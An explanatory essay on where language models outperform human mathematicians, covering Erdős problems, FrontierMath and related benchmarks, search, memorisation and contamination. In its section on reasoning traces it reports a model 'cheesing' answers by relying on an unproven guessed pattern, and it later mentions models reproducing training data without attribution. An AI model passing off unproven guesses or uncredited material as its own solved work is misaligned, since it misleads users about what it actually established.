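# Where Language Models Gain an Edge over Human Experts in Problem Solving

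## What is compared and how an advantage is measured

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that use one. Since the summer of 2025 mathematicians have tried them on research questions, and some of the answers have been new. The most famous came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most specialists believed it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human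 had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

Yet models still fail on most problems of comparable standing. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked 68 open conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and models had together solved 17 by 29 October, many through a single OpenAI release, leaving 51 open. The 17 are not just the easiest of the set, since they include a question from 1931 that Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call probably the longest-standing open problem that Erdős left.

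Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, observes in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that language models make many basic errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas, a combination virtually no trained person would show. Such systems therefore have no obvious place on a single scale from student to professor.

There are four possible explanations for the successes. A model has absorbed results from far more fields than any one person has time to read about. Many open problems are open because nobody with the right training ever spent a week on them, and a model can work through a list that no specialist would bother with. A model may also apply a tool from one branch of mathematics to a question in another, where specialists don't know the tool. And each attempt costs little, so one can run many, discard the wrong answers and keep whatever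 passes a check. All four can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If neglect explains most of the successes, they should become rare on problems that many good people have already tried. If the low cost of attempts explains most of them, spending more on attempts should keep producing solutions.

### From a question to a checked answer

An open problem is a question with no known answer in the published literature. A list of open problems may include some that have already been solved, because its maintainers may not have found the published answer. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he took to be the first fully autonomous AI solution of an open Erdős problem. According to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper.

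An attempt is one run of a model on a problem, from the statement to a final answer or failure. During an attempt, the model writes a long working text, called the reasoning trace, in which it tries ideas and abandons most of them. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a budget. Liam Price, who works with Barreto, does by hand what many harnesses automate. He asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh chatbot check it, and repeats this until a solution looks workable.

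The research organisation Epoch AI runs a more elaborate harness for Bloom's 68 conjectures. The model gets a command line, a text editor, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it must stop at $300 or 72 hours. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular harness and budget. More equipment doesn't always help: Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier test, on conjectures about integer sequences, in which neither the more elaborate agent software nor the library improved on a basic set-up.

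A checker then has to decide whether the attempt succeeded. The checker may be a person, a program, another model or a proof assistant, which is a language for writing proofs so that a program can verify every step. Lean is the most important proof assistant here. A formal proof is one written in such a language and accepted by the checking program.

Formal proofs remove most of the doubt about whether an argument is valid, but they can be much longer than proofs in prose. The OpenAI model's argument against the unit distance conjecture filled 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Lean also verifies only the formal statement it is given, so a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the original question.

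A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with common rules and a score. The usual flaw is contamination, which means that a model's training data included the solution to a problem. A model that recalls an answer gets the same score as one that works it out.

### Four meanings of "better"

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay that grew out of his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao writes the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with almost every term left blank: *some* tools, at *some* expense and with *some* human supervision, will accomplish *some* tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate and at *some* level of quality (Tao, 2026). People who fill in the blanks differently are making different claims, even when they use similar words.

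"Better than an expert" is also ambiguous. It can mean higher accuracy on the same problem, competence in more fields, a lower cost per answer, or more problems tried. A hypothetical case shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose there are 100 open problems spread evenly over ten fields. A specialist in one field spends a year on four of them, at a cost of $120,000. A model attempts each of the 100 once, at $300 per attempt.

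| | Specialist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 4 | 100 |
| Problems solved | 2 | 5 |
| Solved among the four that both tried | 2 | 1 |
| Fields with at least one solution | 1 | 4 |
| Total cost | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost per solution | $60,000 | $6,000 |

The model leads on every measure except accuracy. On the four problems that both tried, the specialist did twice as well. Across all the problems each tried, the specialist succeeded on 50 per cent and the model on 5 per cent. The specialist is therefore the better choice for someone with one important problem to settle, while the model suits someone who has a long list of problems and no preference about which ones get solved.

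The cost figures also leave out the cost of checking proofs. Suppose the model presents a proof as correct for each of the 100 problems, but 95 are wrong, and a referee charges $3,000 to read each one. With these fees included, each correct solution costs $66,000 from the model and $63,000 from the specialist, who submits only two proofs, both correct. The fees eliminate the model's tenfold cost advantage, but a cheap automatic checker would restore most of it.

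In 2025 Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two Google DeepMind researchers tested AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly improves computer programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, while his team, who weren't experts in many of the areas, needed a day or two for each. This is a large lead in range and speed, but it isn't evidence of greater depth.

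Open problems are harder to use for comparison because no one has specified who the expert is. The AI is implicitly compared with everyone who has tried the problem, which may be hundreds of people or none. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and forgotten, with solutions that modified well-known techniques in straightforward ways. They distinguish these from three problems, including the unit distance problem, that were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. Specialists had left both groups of problems open, but we can learn much about specialists only from the second group.

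All four measures count answers, and Tao's essay is mostly about why that isn't enough. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon handle a reasonable fraction of research tasks, and asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. Seeking only as many solutions as possible would reward wrong proofs, so he adds verification, then clear communication, acceptance by other mathematicians, and finally a place in the definitive theory of the field. These goals used to advance together, so mathematicians could use the number of solutions as a proxy for the rest. Tao expects the proxy to fail under heavy optimisation, with proofs produced faster than anyone can digest them. He would call a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even if Lean had accepted it.

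Terence Tao says in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) that engineers and physicists take their mathematics from textbooks and won't dig through the latest papers. He is responding to the idea that people outside mathematics only need the answer. If he is right, language models could be better than experts at producing proofs but no better at producing mathematics that others can use.

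### The Erdős problems as a testing ground

Much of the evidence comes from erdosproblems.com, a website that collects the questions of Erdős (1913–1996). He posed thousands in papers and letters, often offering cash prizes from $10 to thousands of dollars. Bloom started the site in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which questions were still open. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. He hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems presents a snapshot of the database from 17 October 2026. It lists 1,221 problems and counts 576 as resolved. For 313 of those, it also records a solution in Lean.

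The collection suited AI because most of its problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields. The problems also range from easy to very hard, so a system of moderate ability can still solve some, and they are on one public page. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that the AI companies realised such a repository could serve as a benchmark. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, where hobbyists and students soon gathered. To his surprise, they produced most of the early AI results, using publicly available models.

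The same features make the raw count of solved Erdős problems a poor measure. Bloom has criticised its use because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people had already spent on them. He selected 68 problems partly to address this. The subject matter is still narrow, and Epoch AI warns against treating the list as a sample of all mathematics.

### Why announced successes give no success rate

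Tao observes that most of the public evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom take four shortcomings of that evidence from his one paragraph on the subject (reporting bias, undisclosed costs, human guidance and contamination) and add a fifth, the lack of any systematic comparison across models.

Reporting bias is the most serious problem. People announce successes and keep quiet about failures, which leaves what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". Five announced solutions could come from ten attempted problems or from a thousand. The same uncertainty applies to large counts. The 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 address 372 open problems, by the count in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), but they would be much stronger evidence of the model's ability if it had tried 400 problems than if it had tried 40,000. Where people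 have recorded failures, the success rate has been low. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database to log every outcome, and according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, it showed a success rate of one to two per cent in January 2026. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the figure is better evidence of how misleading the announcements were than of what a current model can do.

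The number of problems counted as solved needs checking, even when the total is given. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom checked the nine and found they were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those seven.

Counting only the successful run also understates the cost of a solution, because someone paid for the failed runs too. In Adamczewski and Bloom's own test, each attempt cost at most $300, but only about 3 per cent succeeded, so the expected cost of a solution was roughly $10,000.

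Human guidance is harder to quantify. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was open, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, contributed much more when he used ChatGPT in October 2025 on a question from 1983 about an optimisation method. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu picked out the correct parts and fed them back, and after about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified case. The full result followed a few days later, and it would be odd to credit it to Ryu or the model alone. In January 2026 Tao described a trade-off across the Erdős problems solved by then: the fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly standard, while the difficult papers were largely human work with AI in a supporting role.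 That pattern has since weakened, as a model has now settled two of Bloom's 68 conjectures without human guidance.

Contamination is a matter of degree. At one extreme, the solution already exists in print and the model reproduces it. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly through literature search. Toward the other extreme, the model recombines known techniques in a way that Adamczewski and Bloom would accept as legitimate research. Problem 281 lies in between. The Decoder notes that earlier proofs may have influenced GPT-5.2 Pro's answer, though Tao found the model's proof "rather different". Testing only on open problems excludes plain copying, but it doesn't establish how much of a solution is new, and experts may need a long time to decide that.

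Nobody can tell from these announcements which system is strongest, or when models first became capable of a given proof, because the announcements did not compare models on the same problems. Barreto and Price chose their own problems and used a public OpenAI model, DeepMind ran its own agent on a different set, and the unit distance result came from a model that outsiders could not use.

A controlled test fixes the problems, the budget and the harness in advance and reports every outcome. This gives a true success rate, but only for the kind of problem tested. First Proof tests AI on unpublished research problems whose contributors already know the answer. In its second round, expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems. Four systems took part, so seven in ten is their pooled coverage (the share of problems that at least one attempt solved), and any single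 system may have done worse. The best model solved two of Bloom's 68 conjectures. Those conjectures had no known proof, most had resisted decades of work, and the answers had to be in Lean, whereas First Proof's problems had short proofs that somebody had already found, and its referees read ordinary prose.

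## Breadth of stored knowledge

Breadth of knowledge may explain language models' edge over human experts, because their training data include much of the public literature, from school textbooks to papers in fields whose specialists rarely meet. It is less clear how much of this a model can recall accurately, or how much advantage that recall gives it in solving a problem over an expert who can use a library.

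### How a theorem gets into a model

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers in its formulas, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. Training repeats this over trillions of words. Many of the texts state Wolstenholme's theorem, that for any prime p greater than 3, p² divides the numerator of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(p − 1). For p = 5, the sum is 25/12. A model can't predict statements of the theorem well unless its parameters encode it.

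The theorem is not stored in a separate location, because each parameter contributes to many facts. Researchers can still find where a fact has most of its effect. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed the parameters of a single layer so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave answers consistent with Rome when they reworded the question, so the edit had changed more than one memorised sentence.

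That flexibility matters because problem statements rarely mention the theorem needed to solve them. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, which it revises at each layer using the surrounding words. Passages with similar meanings tend to end up with similar lists, so a description of an object can lead the model to recall what it learned about that object, even if the description never names it.

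In 2025, for example, a contributor to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) conjectured that if you divide each of the squares 1, 4, 9, …, n² by n and add up the remainders, the total never exceeds (n² − 1)/2. For n = 7 the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14, and the limit is 24. Understanding the conjecture takes only long division, but the proof that a model found for $86 uses Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, both standard tools of number theory. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) includes a summary that another model wrote from the accepted Lean proof. The proof compares the total with the total for the negatives of the squares, which is 28 when n = 7. The two totals together never exceed n(n − 1), here 42, so it is enough to show that the first is never larger than the second. That step needs the L-series, which nothing in the wording of the conjecture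 suggests.

### How much a model can hold

Researchers have estimated how much language models can store by training small ones on text whose exact information content they knew. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) wrote a program that invented people and gave each a random birth date, university, employer and other details. A random choice among 256 universities carries eight bits of information, so they could add up the bits in the text. They then used the probability a model assigned to each correct detail to calculate how many of those bits it had stored. The models stored at most about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

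Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, instead used random strings, which contain no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Storage stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The earlier, lower figure is more relevant to theorems because it concerns facts expressed in ordinary sentences.

At two bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would have room for 200 million theorems of 1,000 bits each, if it stored nothing else. Nobody has shown that this rate holds for the largest models or for mathematics, but the margin is wide enough that space is probably not the main constraint, and repetition is a more likely one. A famous theorem appears in thousands of texts, while a lemma in a specialised paper may appear in that paper alone. According to Google DeepMind (2026), scarce data in advanced subjects often leave foundation models (large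 models trained for general use) with a superficial understanding and cause them to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. If so, stored knowledge should be most reliable where people have written most, and least reliable at the edge of research.

### What mathematicians found in the traces

Much of the evidence about recall on hard problems comes from FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in 2024. It has 350 problems in four tiers, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to research. Unlike Bloom's 68 conjectures, which now form a separate benchmark with a similar name, these problems have answers that their authors know. Each answer is a number or formula that a program can grade, and most are too large or complicated to guess. Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of them. According to Scientific American,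 the best of the first models tested on FrontierMath solved less than 2 per cent of the problems.

In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 reasoning traces from o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI model on its highest effort setting. OpenAI had run the model on part of FrontierMath and supplied the raw traces. Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer.

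The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. They gave it at least 3 out of 5 for invoking relevant results on about 66 per cent of the traces, and it often found the right theorem even when the problem's author had disguised the technique. One said that general knowledge and understanding of the question were not the bottleneck.

The recall was also inaccurate, with hallucinations in about 75 per cent of the traces, often misremembered terms or formulas. The model sometimes named the relevant formula but wrote "(…)" where it couldn't supply the details, or tried to fetch web pages that didn't exist. Both percentages describe the same 29 traces, so at least two in five must have combined a decent choice of theorems with something false. The capacity experiments suggest that this happens because a theorem's name appears in many more texts than its exact statement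 does.

Some correct answers involved guesswork. In one trace, the model noticed a pattern, formed a correct conjecture and used it without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct traces, but in most correct traces the model solved the problem as intended. Of the 16 failures, about three came very close to a correct answer, including one that needed only a final summation.

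The most serious complaint was about the model's ideas. One mathematician wrote that it had a handful of favourite approaches and made no real progress once it had tried them all. Another compared it to a keen graduate student who can cite many authors but hasn't absorbed the material. These are opinions about a few traces, and the model dates from January 2025, so the study is better evidence of how recall can fail than of how often it fails now.

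Later reports come mostly from mathematicians who used a model rather than from readers of raw traces. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which the model's developer xAI commissioned in 2025, includes impressions from Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki. Both praised Grok 4's literature searches. On a problem from Panova's research, the model retrieved formulas "which even experts might not know about" and then miscalculated the answer. When a problem's wording hid its subject, the model followed hints in every direction and reached many dead ends.

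Google paid for a similar assessment of its own model in October 2025. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Paata Ivanisvili describes trying the model on eight problems from his research. In six cases it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the cited result. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro did much better with references on the same problems. Dan Romik, the other mathematician in the assessment, received accurate references, including one to a recent paper he hadn't known about. He also asked for a report on a famous open problem, which he found useful as a survey but lacking any original idea for a solution. The finding on originality became outdated sooner than the one on recall, since a model disproved the unit distance conjecture seven months later.

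### One team against eight

A competition that Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 gives a rough idea of how much breadth matters when people also have books and the internet. About forty people, some of them exceptional undergraduates and others specialists with doctorates or doctoral training, formed eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems and could search the web and write programs, but not use generative AI. Seven problems were accessible to strong undergraduates, and the other 16 came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory.

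According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19 per cent of the problems, or between four and five. Together the eight teams solved 35 per cent, or eight problems, counting every problem that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium setting, solved 22 per cent, or five problems.

None of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields. A team without an algebraic geometer might make no headway on a problem that another team's algebraic geometer could solve, and pooling the teams' results makes up for such gaps. If every team had known everything the forty people knew between them, and applied it equally well, pooling would have added nothing. The difference between 19 and 35 per cent therefore gives some measure of how much narrow expertise lowers a small group's score.

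This measure is imperfect because pooling also gives people eight tries at each problem. A team may fail because of a mistake that another team with the same knowledge avoids. Epoch AI recognised this and placed human performance on the competition between the two figures, at about 20 to 30 per cent.

The model's result is less impressive than its rank suggests, because it beat the average team by only about half a problem, and each of the five problems it solved was also solved by at least one human team. Whatever o4-mini had learned about the four fields, it didn't match the forty people combined. But the organisers wanted to compare reasoning, so they chose problems that needed relatively little background or suited the participants' specialities. A random selection from FrontierMath would have favoured the model more. The model was also faster, taking between 5 and 20 minutes per problem,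 and Epoch AI thought the human teams might have improved substantially with more time.

### What a perfect score can show

The hardest problems in FrontierMath, Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve. In 14 months, models went from solving almost none of them to solving all of them.

| Reported | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10% | 5 of 48 |
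| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 98% | 42 of 43 (corrected set) |

The first score comes from Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the technology outlet QbitAI (2026) puts the best result at the July launch closer to 5 per cent. QbitAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, later solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated because it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

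Part of the rise comes from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Eight months earlier, its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) had allowed for errors in only 10 per cent. A model can't earn credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may be too low. The last row of the table therefore isn't strictly comparable with the others.

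The available figures don't support another possible explanation for the scores, which is that OpenAI had access to the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the 20 that it couldn't.

It is harder to decide whether a high score reflects knowledge or reasoning. One published sample problem describes a function that specialists know as the stack-sorting map, but doesn't name it. A formula that Defant published in 2020 reduces the problem to a short calculation. In one attempt Deep Think recalled the formula, though it cited the wrong paper. In others it worked out small cases and extrapolated from the pattern. A mathematician could instead derive the formula from first principles. The grader sees only the final number, which is the same for all three methods.

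Even a full derivation wouldn't settle the question, because knowledge can take the place of invention. Epoch AI notes that someone who knows more of the earlier work has less to reinvent, and that the literature often contains the techniques a problem needs even when the problem's author doesn't realise it. Deep Think solved one Tier 4 problem that no other developer's model had. Its author, Jonathan Novak, explained that it belonged to a fairly large class of limits that one can compute with essentially the same argument. For someone who knows the argument, the main difficulty is recognising that it applies.

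The problem authors' difficulty ratings weakly support this. Deep Think tended to do worse on problems rated as needing more background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precise calculation (−0.24), but its results were barely correlated with the creativity ratings (−0.09). Perhaps the model could often replace the creative step with something it had learned. The authors may also have judged creativity poorly, and Epoch acknowledges that such ratings are hard to standardise.

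Performance on unsolved problems is a better indication. GPT-6 Astra answered nearly every Tier 4 problem but settled only two of Bloom's 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. The requirement for Lean proofs may explain part of the gap. But the writer of a Tier 4 problem must already know a way to solve it, while an open conjecture may need a method that doesn't exist yet. The saturation of Tier 4 is therefore good evidence that a model can now find and carry out known methods at research level across many fields, but much weaker evidence that it can supply a missing one. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) accordingly recommends, among other things, tests made of problems that experts can't solve.

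### Can a specialist look up the rest?

A specialist could reply that breadth matters little because she knows her own field more deeply than any model does, and can read a textbook or ask a colleague when a problem leads outside it. Some evidence supports her. Panova found Grok 4 especially weak in algebraic combinatorics, her own speciality, and Google DeepMind's account of scarce data suggests that other specialists would commonly find the same weakness in their fields.

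But to look something up, a person has to know what to look for. Someone who doesn't recognise the stack-sorting map has no name to type into a search engine, and nothing in the remainder conjecture suggests reading about L-series. The teams at MIT had the internet, and most still fell well short of the pooled score. They had only four and a half hours, which is too short to learn a new field, so the competition didn't test how a specialist would do with a month. In that time she might well close the gap on a problem she cared about, but she would be less likely to do so on a hundred problems in ten fields. She can also use a model's breadth of knowledge herself, by asking it which theorems are relevant and checking the answer.

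Models can look things up too, and several tests have added or removed that access. Epoch AI's October 2025 count pooled many runs of many models on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, an early result that seemed to favour access. Epoch attributed this to the search tool, which it believed the other models lacked. But Epoch's own report on Deep Think says that model also had web search, and it solved only two problems that no other model had. Deep Think ran once and ChatGPT Agent 16 times, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of search.

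GPT-5 Pro provides a closer comparison. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems in the web app, where it could search, and six on Epoch's usual harness, which had no search tool at the time. It solved four of the problems in both set-ups. These numbers are too small to rule out an advantage for either set-up.

OEIS Open, the earlier test in which a library didn't help, is larger and better controlled. Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, randomly chose 100 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences and gave each model up to $200 per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean. Three of the models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) tried the conjectures both with and without the library of 476,000 papers. The weakest of the three scored just under 30 per cent and the other two about 40 per cent, with or without the papers. On 100 conjectures, chance can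 move a score by about five points, so the result rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

The choice of conjectures may explain part of this. For 47 per cent of the full set, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so there may have been little to find. The library of papers also stopped at 2022. The models could rely on their parameters for general techniques, and some failures must have come from writing proofs in Lean, where prose papers are of limited help.

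In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) distinguished between access to old and new literature. They took 40 problems that were still open going into 2026 but had since been solved, and asked seven models to prove the results in Lean under three conditions. In the first, closed-book condition, the models had no access to outside text. In the second, they could search papers, Wikipedia and a mathematicians' question-and-answer site, but only for material that was public before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution. In the third, they had access to the live web. Each model attempted each problem twice in each condition, once with the option to stop early and once under pressure to continue until its three hours ran out.

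Across all 14 runs, with 560 attempts per condition, the models produced 28 accepted proofs with no literature, 25 with the older literature and 181 with the live web. The older literature did not help overall, although with so few successes the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Three problems with short constructions accounted for 44 of the 53 proofs in the first two conditions, so the models could not solve most of the listed problems with or without the older literature.

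The large increase came almost entirely from finding existing solutions online. In 167 of the 181 live-web successes, the model had fetched a page containing a solution or leading to one. Problem 152 on Bloom's site is typical. Models failed all 28 attempts without the live web but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a Lean proof. Without a record of the pages opened, an observer could have mistaken any of these successes for a new solution.

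Even with the live web, the best run produced only 27 of the 40 proofs. Yao and colleagues conclude that the models could still get better at finding information. This weakness may help explain why older papers helped so little. Alternatively, the models may already have learned whatever was useful in those papers, and neither experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. To do so, researchers could give the model the one older paper that the eventual solution relied on and see whether it could then complete the proof.

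## Known methods applied to neglected problems

If no specialist has worked seriously on an open question, a model can settle it without knowing more than specialists do. Mathematicians pose many more questions than they have time to study, so a model that tries ordinary techniques on every question in a list will sometimes be the first to try a technique that works.

A hypothetical calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose one open problem in ten is easy, meaning that a competent specialist has an even chance of solving it in one serious attempt, and the rest are beyond everyone's present methods. If nobody has tried any of the 700 problems on a list, about 70 of them are easy, and a model as good as the specialist should solve about 35 with one attempt each. If five specialists have each tried all 700 and solved none, only about one in 290 is likely to be easy, and the same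 model should solve about one.

Changes on Bloom's website suggest that attention alone can shorten a list of open problems. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems there changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before hobbyists began posting AI solutions. Some of these changes only recorded that somebody had rediscovered or verified an old proof.

### Ten solutions that already existed

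In October 2025 the site listed more than 600 problems as open. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing it one idle evening, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He and another mathematician, Mark Sellke, gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339, about how common certain sums of distinct numbers must be. Its first answer included a published solution, they report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies from OpenAI. The problem comes from a 100-page paper full of other problems, which about 700 later works cite, so searching those works by hand would have taken a very long time.

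Sawhney and Sellke then ran the same kind of search on every problem marked open. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of them and noteworthy partial results on ten more. Sellke publicly described the ten as "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. According to The Decoder, he explained that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

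Some critics then understated the difficulty of the search. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. Problem 515 concerns integrals along a path to infinity, for a certain class of functions of a complex variable. The paper that settles it proves a more general result about "subharmonic" functions and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so the wording of the problem is little help in finding it. The answer to problem 1043 was a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

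In one case GPT-5 also made an easy deduction that an ordinary search engine would not have made. Problem 750 asks for a graph with infinite chromatic number in which every set of m vertices includes nearly m/2 with no edges between them. GPT-5 found a paper about large bipartite subgraphs, whose vertices split into two sides with no edges inside either side. It pointed out that the larger side is a set of the required kind, which gives a partial result.

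Finding a forgotten solution saves other people's time. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on problem 490 and recommended it to others before he found that a paper with the vague title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had already solved it. Unsuccessful searches are useful too. Bloom and Tao began to post them on the site, and Sawhney and Sellke describe them as a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.

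Still, a successful search is evidence that a model can recognise the same mathematics in different words, not that it could have produced the proof. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has found a proof or produced one. In another case from the OpenAI collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code they had been curious about for years. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant proof of a lower bound. They later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the bound nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof.

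### Seven hundred problems in a week

A systematic sweep attempts every problem on a list. An automatic filter discards most of the answers, people check the rest, and someone searches the literature for earlier solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many problems remained after each stage. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Its built-in checker reads proofs written in ordinary prose.

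| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker rated as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 5 |

The checker made the project feasible, since the team could not have read 700 answers. Even so, people graded 200 answers and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians, mostly from other specialities, reduced the pool to 27 candidates, which experts then examined closely.

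Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 were worthless because they answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Usually Aletheia had used a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. Sometimes the site or Erdős had misstated the problem. A proof assistant would not have caught these mistakes.

The literature search took the team longest. They at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts found earlier work. For five of the other eight problems, Aletheia itself had found a published solution. For the remaining three, it had produced a proof, and people later found a published solution. Feng and colleagues saw no sign in the logs that Aletheia had copied these three solutions, but they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its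 training data without attribution. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones.

The success rate for new solutions was therefore at most 5 in 700, or 0.7 per cent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, points out that the higher figure of 13 in 700 mixes solutions with answers found in the literature, and that some of the 700 problems were never really open.

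Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". Their experts judged that none of the five new solutions deserved a research paper of its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. Three of the five settled only part of a problem. Another, for problem 652, followed immediately from published results. The most substantial was for problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational. People and AI systems then generalised that solution into a full paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a formal proof of that work in 8,513 lines of Lean.

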